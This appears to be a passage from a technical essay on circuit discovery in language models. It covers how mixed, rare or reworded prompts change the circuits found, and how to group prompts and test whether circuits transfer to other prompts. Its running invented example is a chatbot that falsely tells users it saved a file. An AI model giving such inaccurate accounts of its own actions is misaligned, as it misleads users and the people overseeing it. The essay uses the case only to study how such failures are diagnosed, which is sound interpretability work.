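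The list of connections also shows no sign that two mechanisms were joined. In the earlier version, Rai and colleagues found circuits for mixtures in steps of 10%, from pure addition to pure boxes, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The two pure circuits overlapped by 0.26, meaning they shared about 41% of their connections. Circuits from neighbouring mixtures overlapped by 0.79 to 0.89. The circuit changed gradually as the mixture changed, with no sharp boundary between the two mechanisms.

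Scoring the mixed circuit separately on each task doesn't reveal the problem, because the circuit does well on both. To see it, the researcher has to find a circuit for each task and test each one on the other's prompts. In an incident investigation, she would have to guess how to divide the prompts, for instance into long and short conversations, before she has found any mechanism. She also needs to keep the circuits small. In the earlier version, the entity-binding circuit did poorly at addition until it contained about 20% of the model's connections. Larger circuits contain enough of the model to do both tasks, so the cross-test would show no difference.

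The choice of method also matters. With EAP, a simpler relative of EAP-IG that takes less compute, the half-and-half circuit scored only 0.08 on entity binding. EAP's circuit from binding prompts alone scored 0.00 on the same task, so the low score doesn't show that one mechanism crowded out the other. EAP failed on this version of the task, a list of two boxes separated by a comma, although its circuits for lists of four or more boxes scored at least 0.79 on their own prompts. An investigator who used EAP on a mixed incident set could find only the mechanism it happened to trace and see no sign that the model used a different one on half of her prompts.

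### When one mechanism is rare

An incident set rarely splits evenly between two mechanisms, so the unequal mixtures matter more. In the earlier version of the paper by Rai and colleagues, the circuit from a set of only entity-binding prompts scored 5.8% on addition. When addition prompts made up 10% of the set, the score on addition rose to 87.1%. The revised paper's unequal mixtures on Llama gave similar results.

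This is reassuring for anyone worried about losing a minority task, since averaging had cut the scores of the addition-only connections to a tenth. A circuit with 5% of a million connections holds about 50,000, and a small fraction of the connections gets most of the attribution on any one prompt. The majority task probably has far too few strong connections to fill the circuit, which leaves room for the minority task's connections.

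But the smallest minority they tested was 10%, and many circuits in the literature are far smaller than 5%, because someone has to read them. In an invented example with a minority below 10%, a set contains 95 failures from one mechanism and 5 from another, and the researcher keeps the top four of six connections.

| Connection | Average score, 95 majority prompts | Average score, 5 minority prompts | Average over all 100 | Kept? |
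|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.380 | Yes |
| Shared | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | Yes |
| Majority 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.190 | Yes |
| Majority 3 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Minority 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.030 | No |
| Minority 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.020 | No |

The connection called Minority 1 has the highest score in the table, but it loses its place to Majority 3, which hardly matters to anything. If p is the minority's share of the prompts and r is the ratio of the two connections' scores within their own groups, Minority 1 gets in only when

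p > 1 / (1 + r).

Here r is 0.60 / 0.06 = 10, so the minority would have to make up more than 9.1% of the set. With ten minority prompts in a hundred, Minority 1 would have replaced Majority 3.

She would not notice the problem from the faithfulness score. If the circuit scores 0.95 on the majority prompts and 0.10 on the minority, the average is 0.91. Even if it scored zero on all five minority prompts, the average would be 0.90.

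A list of scores for individual prompts would reveal the minority, because five scores would be far below the others. The researcher should print this list in any case, since it takes almost no effort. It would not help with the half-and-half set, where the circuit does reasonably well on both kinds of prompt. Oversampling the rare kind, as in a stratified sample, therefore brings the minority's connections into the circuit but may lead the researcher to mistake two mechanisms for one.

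### Variants of a single task

A person can easily tell addition prompts from boxes prompts, but conversations from one incident usually look much more alike. It therefore matters more whether prompts that differ only slightly can trigger different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues tested this on four tasks in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama, leaving out combinations where a model did the task badly.

The indirect object identification task uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". Its variants add a third person, insert a filler sentence, put the sentence in the passive or replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". The box task varies the length of the list, the position of the box in question, the punctuation and the labels on the boxes. The addition problems are written in symbols or words and have two or three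 numbers. In the last task, the model continues a repeated sequence of names.

They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. A circuit found on variant 1 transfers to variant 2 if it does about as well there as variant 2's own circuit, with any shortfall inside a noise floor. They estimated the noise floor by recomputing the scores on randomly resampled data. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

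Many of the one-way results seem to occur because the harder variant needs everything the easier one needs, and more. On Llama, the circuit from two-person prompts scored 0.57 on three-person prompts, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit. The three-person circuit also scored 0.98 on two-person prompts, better than the two-person circuit's 0.90. An investigator who finds a circuit on her simplest failures might therefore fail to explain the complicated ones, while a circuit from the complicated failures may cover both.

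Other one-way results are probably due more to the search than to the model. On Qwen2.5, the circuit found on box prompts with full stops scored only 0.45 on those prompts, while the circuit found on prompts with commas scored 1.07 on them. The full-stop circuit also failed on the comma prompts, which was likely given how badly it explained its own data.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms. The table gives the shortfalls in percentage points.

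| Variants | Model | First variant's circuit on the second | Second variant's circuit on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names / "Person X" | GPT-2 | 27.0 | 12.7 |
| Names / "Person X" | Qwen2.5 | 7.8 | 26.9 |
| Names / "Person X" | Llama | 14.2 | 10.1 |
| Three people / filler sentence | Llama | 6.4 | 24.2 |
| Third box / last of eight | Qwen2.5 | 53.8 | 12.1 |
| Fourth box / last of eight | Qwen2.5 | 30.1 | 5.9 |
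| First box / last of eight | Llama | 39.0 | 18.1 |

One of these barely qualifies, since its shortfall was 5.9 points and the noise floor was 5.3. The box results fit earlier work, cited in the paper, that found three interacting mechanisms in a task where researchers had previously described a single circuit.

The first three rows are a concern for anyone who studies redacted conversations, because software that removes identifying details often replaces names with placeholders much like "Person X". The model still gave the right answer on nearly all of these prompts, but circuits found on the placeholder version lost between 10 and 27 points on the version with names. These prompts are single sentences in which the task depends on the names, so the effect may well be smaller in a long conversation where names matter less.

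Seven of the 136 pairs failed both ways, but that rate isn't an estimate of how often real tasks hide a second mechanism. By a count of the variants, 101 of the pairs come from the box task, because its lists come in seven lengths and eight positions. Three of those 101 pairs failed both ways, compared with four of the 21 pairs from indirect object identification. The pairs also aren't independent, since all three box failures involve the last position in the list.

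Transfer is also a better test than comparing lists of connections. The circuits in the seven failing pairs overlapped by 0.30 to 0.48, but even circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also found circuits with different connections that did the same computation.

### Grouping prompts before averaging

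Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups prompts by how the model processes them before averaging. The method first scores every connection on each prompt separately. For each prompt, it marks the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score, which gives a long list of yeses and noes, one for each connection. It compresses each list to 20 numbers and groups the prompts with k-means, which Clio also uses to group summaries. Then it finds a separate circuit for each group.

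The algorithm grouped about 1,000 prompts, drawn evenly from several tasks, without task labels. It made seven groups on GPT-2, seven on Qwen2.5 and eleven on Llama, and every group contained prompts from a single task. On GPT-2, it also put indirect-object prompts with two names, three names and placeholders in separate groups.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result using another tracing method. The circuits for individual indirect-object prompts clustered by prompt format, such as which of the two names came first. In GPT-2, one attention head did the same job in both word orders but responded to different incoming signals. A researcher who compared only the circuits' components would have found that head in both and might have assumed it worked the same way each time.

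To check that the groups are useful, one can score each test prompt with whichever group's circuit does best on it. In the earlier version of their paper, Rai and colleagues reported 86% for GPT-2 by this measure, against 64% for a single circuit. But circuits from random groups also did much better than the single circuit. Some of the gain comes from taking the best of several scores. If the scores of seven circuits varied independently around 64%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best would average nearly 78% without any of the circuits having found a separate mechanism. The revised paper uses the measure only to check that the circuits together cover the prompts.

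Grouping prompts by attribution is harder within a single task than across several. Within a single task, it clearly beat random grouping only where the mechanisms differed most. The algorithm separated names from placeholders perfectly on all three models. In the box task, it put prompts about the first box and most prompts about the last box into their own groups, but it mixed the positions in between. It could not separate commas from full stops at all. Some of these mixed groups may be correct, because prompts that the model handles alike belong together.

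In the within-task tests, Rai and colleagues also helped the algorithm by setting the number of groups by hand to match the number of variants. An investigator would not know this number. Their automatic rule for choosing it typically made ten groups when there were two or three variants. An investigator would probably do better to ask for too many groups than too few, because she can merge two groups afterwards if their circuits work on each other's prompts.

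The mixtures were also evenly balanced, and k-means has trouble with lopsided ones. It chooses groups that make the squared distances between prompts and the centre of their group as small as possible, so a split of a large group can count for more than the isolation of a small one. Suppose that she asks for two groups, and that the prompts with the majority mechanism come in two equally common phrasings. If the phrasing and the mechanism affect separate connections, simple geometry gives the point at which the algorithm starts to split by phrasing instead of by mechanism:

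- In a 50/50 set, the phrasings must be more than about 1.4 times as far apart as the mechanisms.
- In a 95/5 set, they need to be only 0.45 times as far apart.

In the lopsided set, she could get two neat groups that differ in phrasing but share a mechanism, with the five odd prompts mixed into one of them. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the method may only partly recover rare mechanisms. Asking for more groups helps here too, but five prompts would still be few for finding a circuit and testing it on held-out prompts.

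### From short prompts to real conversations

These prompts are all short and templated, and each stops just before a one-token answer. The researchers tested addition only on Llama, partly because the other two models split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. A chatbot that falsely says it has saved a file does so in a whole sentence. To apply the formula, a researcher has to pick one point in that sentence, such as where the model writes "saved" rather than "couldn't", and measure the gap between those two words. The circuit she finds will explain that choice of word, but if the false claim was already settled three sentences earlier, she has picked the wrong point to study.

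The experiments also cover tasks the models usually get right. Some failures in a log happen only once in a thousand attempts, so the model's preference at the crucial word may be close to even or reversed. The denominator of the faithfulness formula could then be tiny, as it seems to have been for the coloured boxes.

Choosing counterfactuals is a harder problem, because each mechanism needs its own kind and the researcher doesn't yet know which conversations have which mechanism. An attribution score measures the effect of the difference between a prompt and its counterfactual, so a connection that carries the same thing in both versions scores zero. If she changes the error message that the saving tool returned in the invented log of false save claims, she will find the connections that handle error messages, which matter in mechanism A. In a stale-file case (mechanism C), there may be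 no error message to change, and she needs the connections that carry the earlier save.

Rai and colleagues knew which task each prompt came from and made counterfactuals by a different rule for each task, such as swapping a name, asking about a missing box or substituting another sum. Their algorithm wasn't given the labels, but its input scores depended on these rules, which may have made the tasks easier to separate. The same may apply to the three-person prompts, where the rule replaced two names instead of one. Repeating the experiment with a single rule for all prompts, such as replacing every activation with its average over a large body of text, would show how much this mattered.

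Real conversations also vary in topic, language, length and tools, usually by far more than two phrasings of a sum do. These differences would affect the attribution scores, and k-means might group the conversations by language rather than by mechanism. Comparing each failure with a good answer to the same prompt, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did, should cancel much of this variation. None of these studies combined this comparison with grouping.

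A company could test the whole procedure on its own records. It would need two past failures whose causes engineers had already found inside the model or its training, and the model versions that produced them. It could then mix conversations from the two failures at a ratio of 95 to 5, run the grouping without labels, and check whether the conversations from the smaller set were grouped together.

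## How much the result changes when the prompts are redrawn

An investigator could draw many different incident prompt sets from the same log. Rai and colleagues deliberately changed the mix of tasks in their sets, but a fresh draw with the same mix can also give a different circuit. The investigator needs to know how much the circuit varies between draws before she blames a failure on any particular connection.

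### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap that Rai and colleagues used (connections in both circuits divided by connections in either):

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. If two circuits have ten connections each and share eight, they have twelve different connections between them, so J = 8/12 = 0.67. This is lower than the fraction of each circuit's connections that are shared, which is 80%. For circuits of equal size, that fraction is 2J / (1 + J).

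Two random circuits that each contain 5% of a model's connections would have a J of about 0.03. J is volatile for small circuits, since replacing one of six connections lowers it from 1 to 0.71, while replacing one of a thousand hardly changes it.

### Scores that vary from prompt to prompt

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average in a survey. They first used exact replacement to measure how much each connection in GPT-2 Small mattered on each prompt, both on the indirect object task and on a task where the model completes a span of years with a later year. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was typically close to half its mean. With EAP, a faster gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise to scores that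 already varied.

Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but small errors still matter near the cut-off for including a connection in the circuit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two connections have true average scores of 0.11 and 0.10, that each connection's score has a standard deviation across prompts of 1.5 times its mean, and that the circuit has room for only one. If the scores vary independently, the weaker connection is chosen about a third of the time with 100 prompts, about 8% of the time with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000.

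### Three ways of changing the prompts

Méloux and colleagues then looked at how whole circuits changed, using EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Their third task was subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb.

They changed the prompts by bootstrapping them, drawing new prompts of the same kind, and paraphrasing them. The bootstrap draws a new set of the same size from the existing prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% not at all. They repeated the bootstrap 100 times and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's, and the coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

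| Change to the prompts | Mean circuit error | CV of error | Mean Jaccard index | CV of Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.440 | 0.123 | 0.561 | 0.335 |
| New data of the same kind | 0.300 | 0.094 | 0.790 | 0.132 |
| Paraphrase | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.799 | 0.131 |

The paraphrase row looks best partly because it omits subject-verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple to reword. On that task, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of prompts, which raises the average error in the other two rows. Paraphrasing and new data had nearly the same effect on the five model-task combinations that appear in all three rows, where the mean errors are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15 and the mean overlaps are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

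For the basic Llama model on indirect objects, the circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 on new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism persists when prompts are reworded. But a bootstrap sample should differ from the original by about as much as a fresh sample of the same size does, so a gap this large suggests that the two collections of prompts also differed in size or content. The table therefore doesn't show clearly that sampling noise matters more than wording.

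The study tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations in the bootstrap results, only GPT-2 on subject-verb agreement meets this standard, and it scores 1.00 because its circuit has a single connection. The Llama circuits for that task scored 0.66 and 0.69, much higher than the same models' circuits for the other tasks, but they had errors of 0.80 and 0.75, so a fairly stable circuit can still be a poor account of what the model does.

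Changing the method's settings while keeping the prompts fixed also changed the circuits. For the years task on the instruction-tuned Llama, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. Their errors were 0.20 and 0.19.

### A steadier way of scoring

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, asked how much of this instability comes from the scoring method. For each of the same three tasks, they started with about 10,000 prompts, drew four subsets of 1,000, and found a circuit for each subset, which gave them six pairs of circuits to compare. They repeated this for each sentence template on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

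EAP-IG changes the input from the counterfactual to the real prompt in K small steps. It multiplies the total change in a connection's activation by the average gradient along the way. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step, and adds up the results:

EAP-IG score = (total change in activation) × (average gradient over the K steps)

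CEAP score = sum over the steps of (gradient at the step) × (change in activation during the step)

Suppose that an activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 10, and by 9 in the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives 10 × 5.5 = 55. CEAP gives 10 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 19, which is close to the connection's actual contribution. EAP-IG overstates the contribution because most of the change happened where the gradient was small.

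CEAP's circuits overlapped across subsets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, using about the same amount of compute. Some of the instability therefore comes from the scoring method, and an investigator can reduce it without collecting more prompts. CEAP's circuits were not consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour.

### Different wording, different circuits

A better score did not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject-verb prompts in many templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]", and identified a circuit for each prompt separately. In GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost nothing between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

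They also report a circuit that failed badly on another prompt. The circuit came from a prompt that began "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the other prompt was a fragment about teachers and a parent. The two prompts' circuits had 712 and 754 connections and shared about 164 of them (a Jaccard index of 0.126), while two random circuits of those sizes in GPT-2 Small would share about 17. On the teachers prompt, the full model gave the right verbs 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones, but the senators circuit gave the wrong verbs 22 points more. The teachers circuit still put the right verbs 26 points ahead on the senators prompt, compared with 34 for that prompt's own circuit.

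Wu and colleagues conclude that models use different algorithms for different templates, and that no one may ever find a comprehensive circuit for a task because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* supports them with a tracing method that needs no counterfactual prompts, so the choice of counterfactual can't have caused the grouping. Its circuits for indirect object prompts clustered by name order in GPT-2, but by smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the model reused the same components, but the signals passing between them were often specific to one language. An investigator who can't test every variable therefore can't rely on another model's results to choose which ones to stratify by.

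### Why a different circuit may be the same mechanism

Makou and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't infer different mechanisms from different circuits. They used a copying task in which the model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, and must then repeat the target. They kept the task the same but drew the words from four bands, based on how common the words were in the training data, and from a control set with the natural mix of frequencies.

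For each of five Pythia models, the study used three separately drawn sets of prompts per condition and found a circuit for each set, 75 in total. It found them with ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes without them. The table compares the overlap between circuits from the same band, found on separately drawn prompts, with the overlap between circuits from different bands.

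| Model | Same band, prompts redrawn | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, rare and common words gave an overlap of 0.37, and two sets of equally common words gave an overlap almost as low. Without that second comparison, shown in the middle column, an investigator might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. The gap between the columns is statistically reliable in every model but never more than 0.032.

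Makou and colleagues then tested whether the remaining differences mattered. Many connections appeared in only one band's circuits, and just 1% to 2% of those appeared in all three draws. Adding these single-band connections to a core found in all five conditions improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. A core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands and found them interchangeable. They conclude that the model has several ways to do the same computation, and that small differences between samples determine which ones the algorithm keeps.

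Circuits did not transfer perfectly between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. The explanation is plausible, because common-word circuits mostly transferred better on a subject-verb task where rare-word circuits were not systematically larger.

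Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that do the same job. They trained a search to find a small set of connections in GPT-2 that performs the indirect object task with all other connections set to zero. They then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first result. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96 (a Jaccard index of 4.1%), yet both were correct on every prompt.

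Their explanation starts from the fact that a model's output is roughly a sum of many contributions. Suppose that six connections contribute 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 towards the right answer, and that a total of 5 is enough. The first two connections add up to 5, and so do the other four. A large model has many more combinations, so many circuits with little overlap can give the same answer.

The penalty makes such pairs easier to find, but Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times from random starting points without the penalty. The circuits averaged 987 connections and 99.95% accuracy, and only 20 connections appeared in all of them. The runs disagree less than this suggests, because a connection that the search finds 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 runs. In a separate test with EAP, replacing only the people's names in the prompts changed the circuit.

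Accuracy is also easy to score well on here, because a circuit counts as correct if it gives the right name more probability than the wrong one, and guessing would score 50%. Two circuits could both be correct on these prompts and still behave differently on harder ones.

Makou and colleagues describe their findings as one mechanism with many possible circuits, while Chen and colleagues describe theirs as several mechanisms working side by side. On either account, the circuit can change between two samples even if the model's method hasn't.

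This kind of redundancy also affects repairs. Chen and colleagues found three connections that achieved 86.7% accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. An engineer who switched off only one might conclude that it had nothing to do with the behaviour.

The three also seemed necessary as a group. Removing them from circuits already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded them found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But this depended on mixing prompts with different name orders. When Chen and colleagues split the prompts by the order of the two names and searched each half separately, they found small circuits that worked well without any of the three.

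### Telling the two readings apart

Low overlap is evidence of different mechanisms only if it is clearly lower than the overlap between redrawn samples of the same kind. The frequency bands barely met this standard. The two groups of templates met it easily, because overlap was high within each group and almost zero between them.

The decisive test is to run each circuit on the other sample's prompts, as Rai and colleagues did with their task variants. If both circuits transfer, the difference in their connections probably arose by chance in the search, but if both fail, the mechanisms probably differ. If only one fails, as in most of Rai and colleagues' pairs, the evidence for different mechanisms is weaker. Wu and colleagues show a clear failure in only one direction and for a single pair of prompts, so their case for separate algorithms depends mainly on the overlap.

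The investigator has to keep only the chosen connections when she runs the test, but many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which could make almost any circuit seem to transfer.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models on an artificial task with two cues, one requiring the model to copy a word from the prompt and the other requiring it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list. Switching off components directly showed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference in those models.

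That control worked because the two rules give different answers. Two mechanisms that agree on every prompt in the set would both pass a transfer test. Suppose the circuits for false save claims in long and short conversations barely overlap, but each reproduces the claim on the other's prompts. The investigator could delete the earlier save from the long conversations and run both circuits again. If the claim disappears with only one circuit, only that circuit depends on the earlier save, and the model probably has two mechanisms for the same mistake.

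The copying experiment's negative result has limits, because the experiment could reliably detect only advantages of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points or more, depending on the model. It also compared connections between whole components, so it would have missed the kind of difference that *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports, where the same component receives different signals.

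### How many prompts are enough

Random noise in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so an investigator needs four times as many prompts to halve it. She can use the bootstrap to decide when to stop adding more. With a gradient method, she can store each prompt's scores once and average them again for every bootstrap sample, so a hundred samples take little more computation than one. Methods such as ACDC have to repeat the whole search for each sample. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time (on the specialised chips that run AI models), which limited how many draws they could make.

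If the Jaccard index keeps rising as the investigator adds prompts, the set is still too small. If it levels off at a low value, more prompts from the same source won't help much. She should then try a steadier score such as CEAP, or check whether the set mixes several kinds of prompt or the model has several equivalent routes.

A high index means the search gives consistent results on this source, but it doesn't reflect the conversations that the source left out. In the invented log of false save claims, mechanism A accounts for 99.1% of the user reports. Circuits from bootstrap samples of those 1,816 reports would probably agree closely, but none would contain a connection that matters only for stale files, because users never reported a stale-file case. Ten times as many reports would make the circuit more stable but leave the same gap, just as larger samples of PRISM ratings gave narrower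 intervals around a wrong average.

A larger sample can make the circuit more likely to omit a rare mechanism. Stale files make up 2% of all failures in that log. By the formula for unequal mixtures, a connection that matters only for stale files enters the circuit only if it is more than 49 times as strong, on those prompts, as the majority connection it would have to displace. If a random set of 20 failures includes one stale file, that file is 5% of the prompts, and a connection 20 times as strong would be included. With 2,000 failures, the share of stale files is close to 2%, and the same connection is left out nearly every time.

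An investigator with 1,000 failures could instead divide them into four groups of 250, for example by conversation length and by whether a user reported the failure. Each group's average scores would be about twice as noisy as those from all 1,000. But she could redraw the prompts within each group to learn how much overlap between circuits to expect by chance, and then run each group's circuit on the other three groups' prompts.
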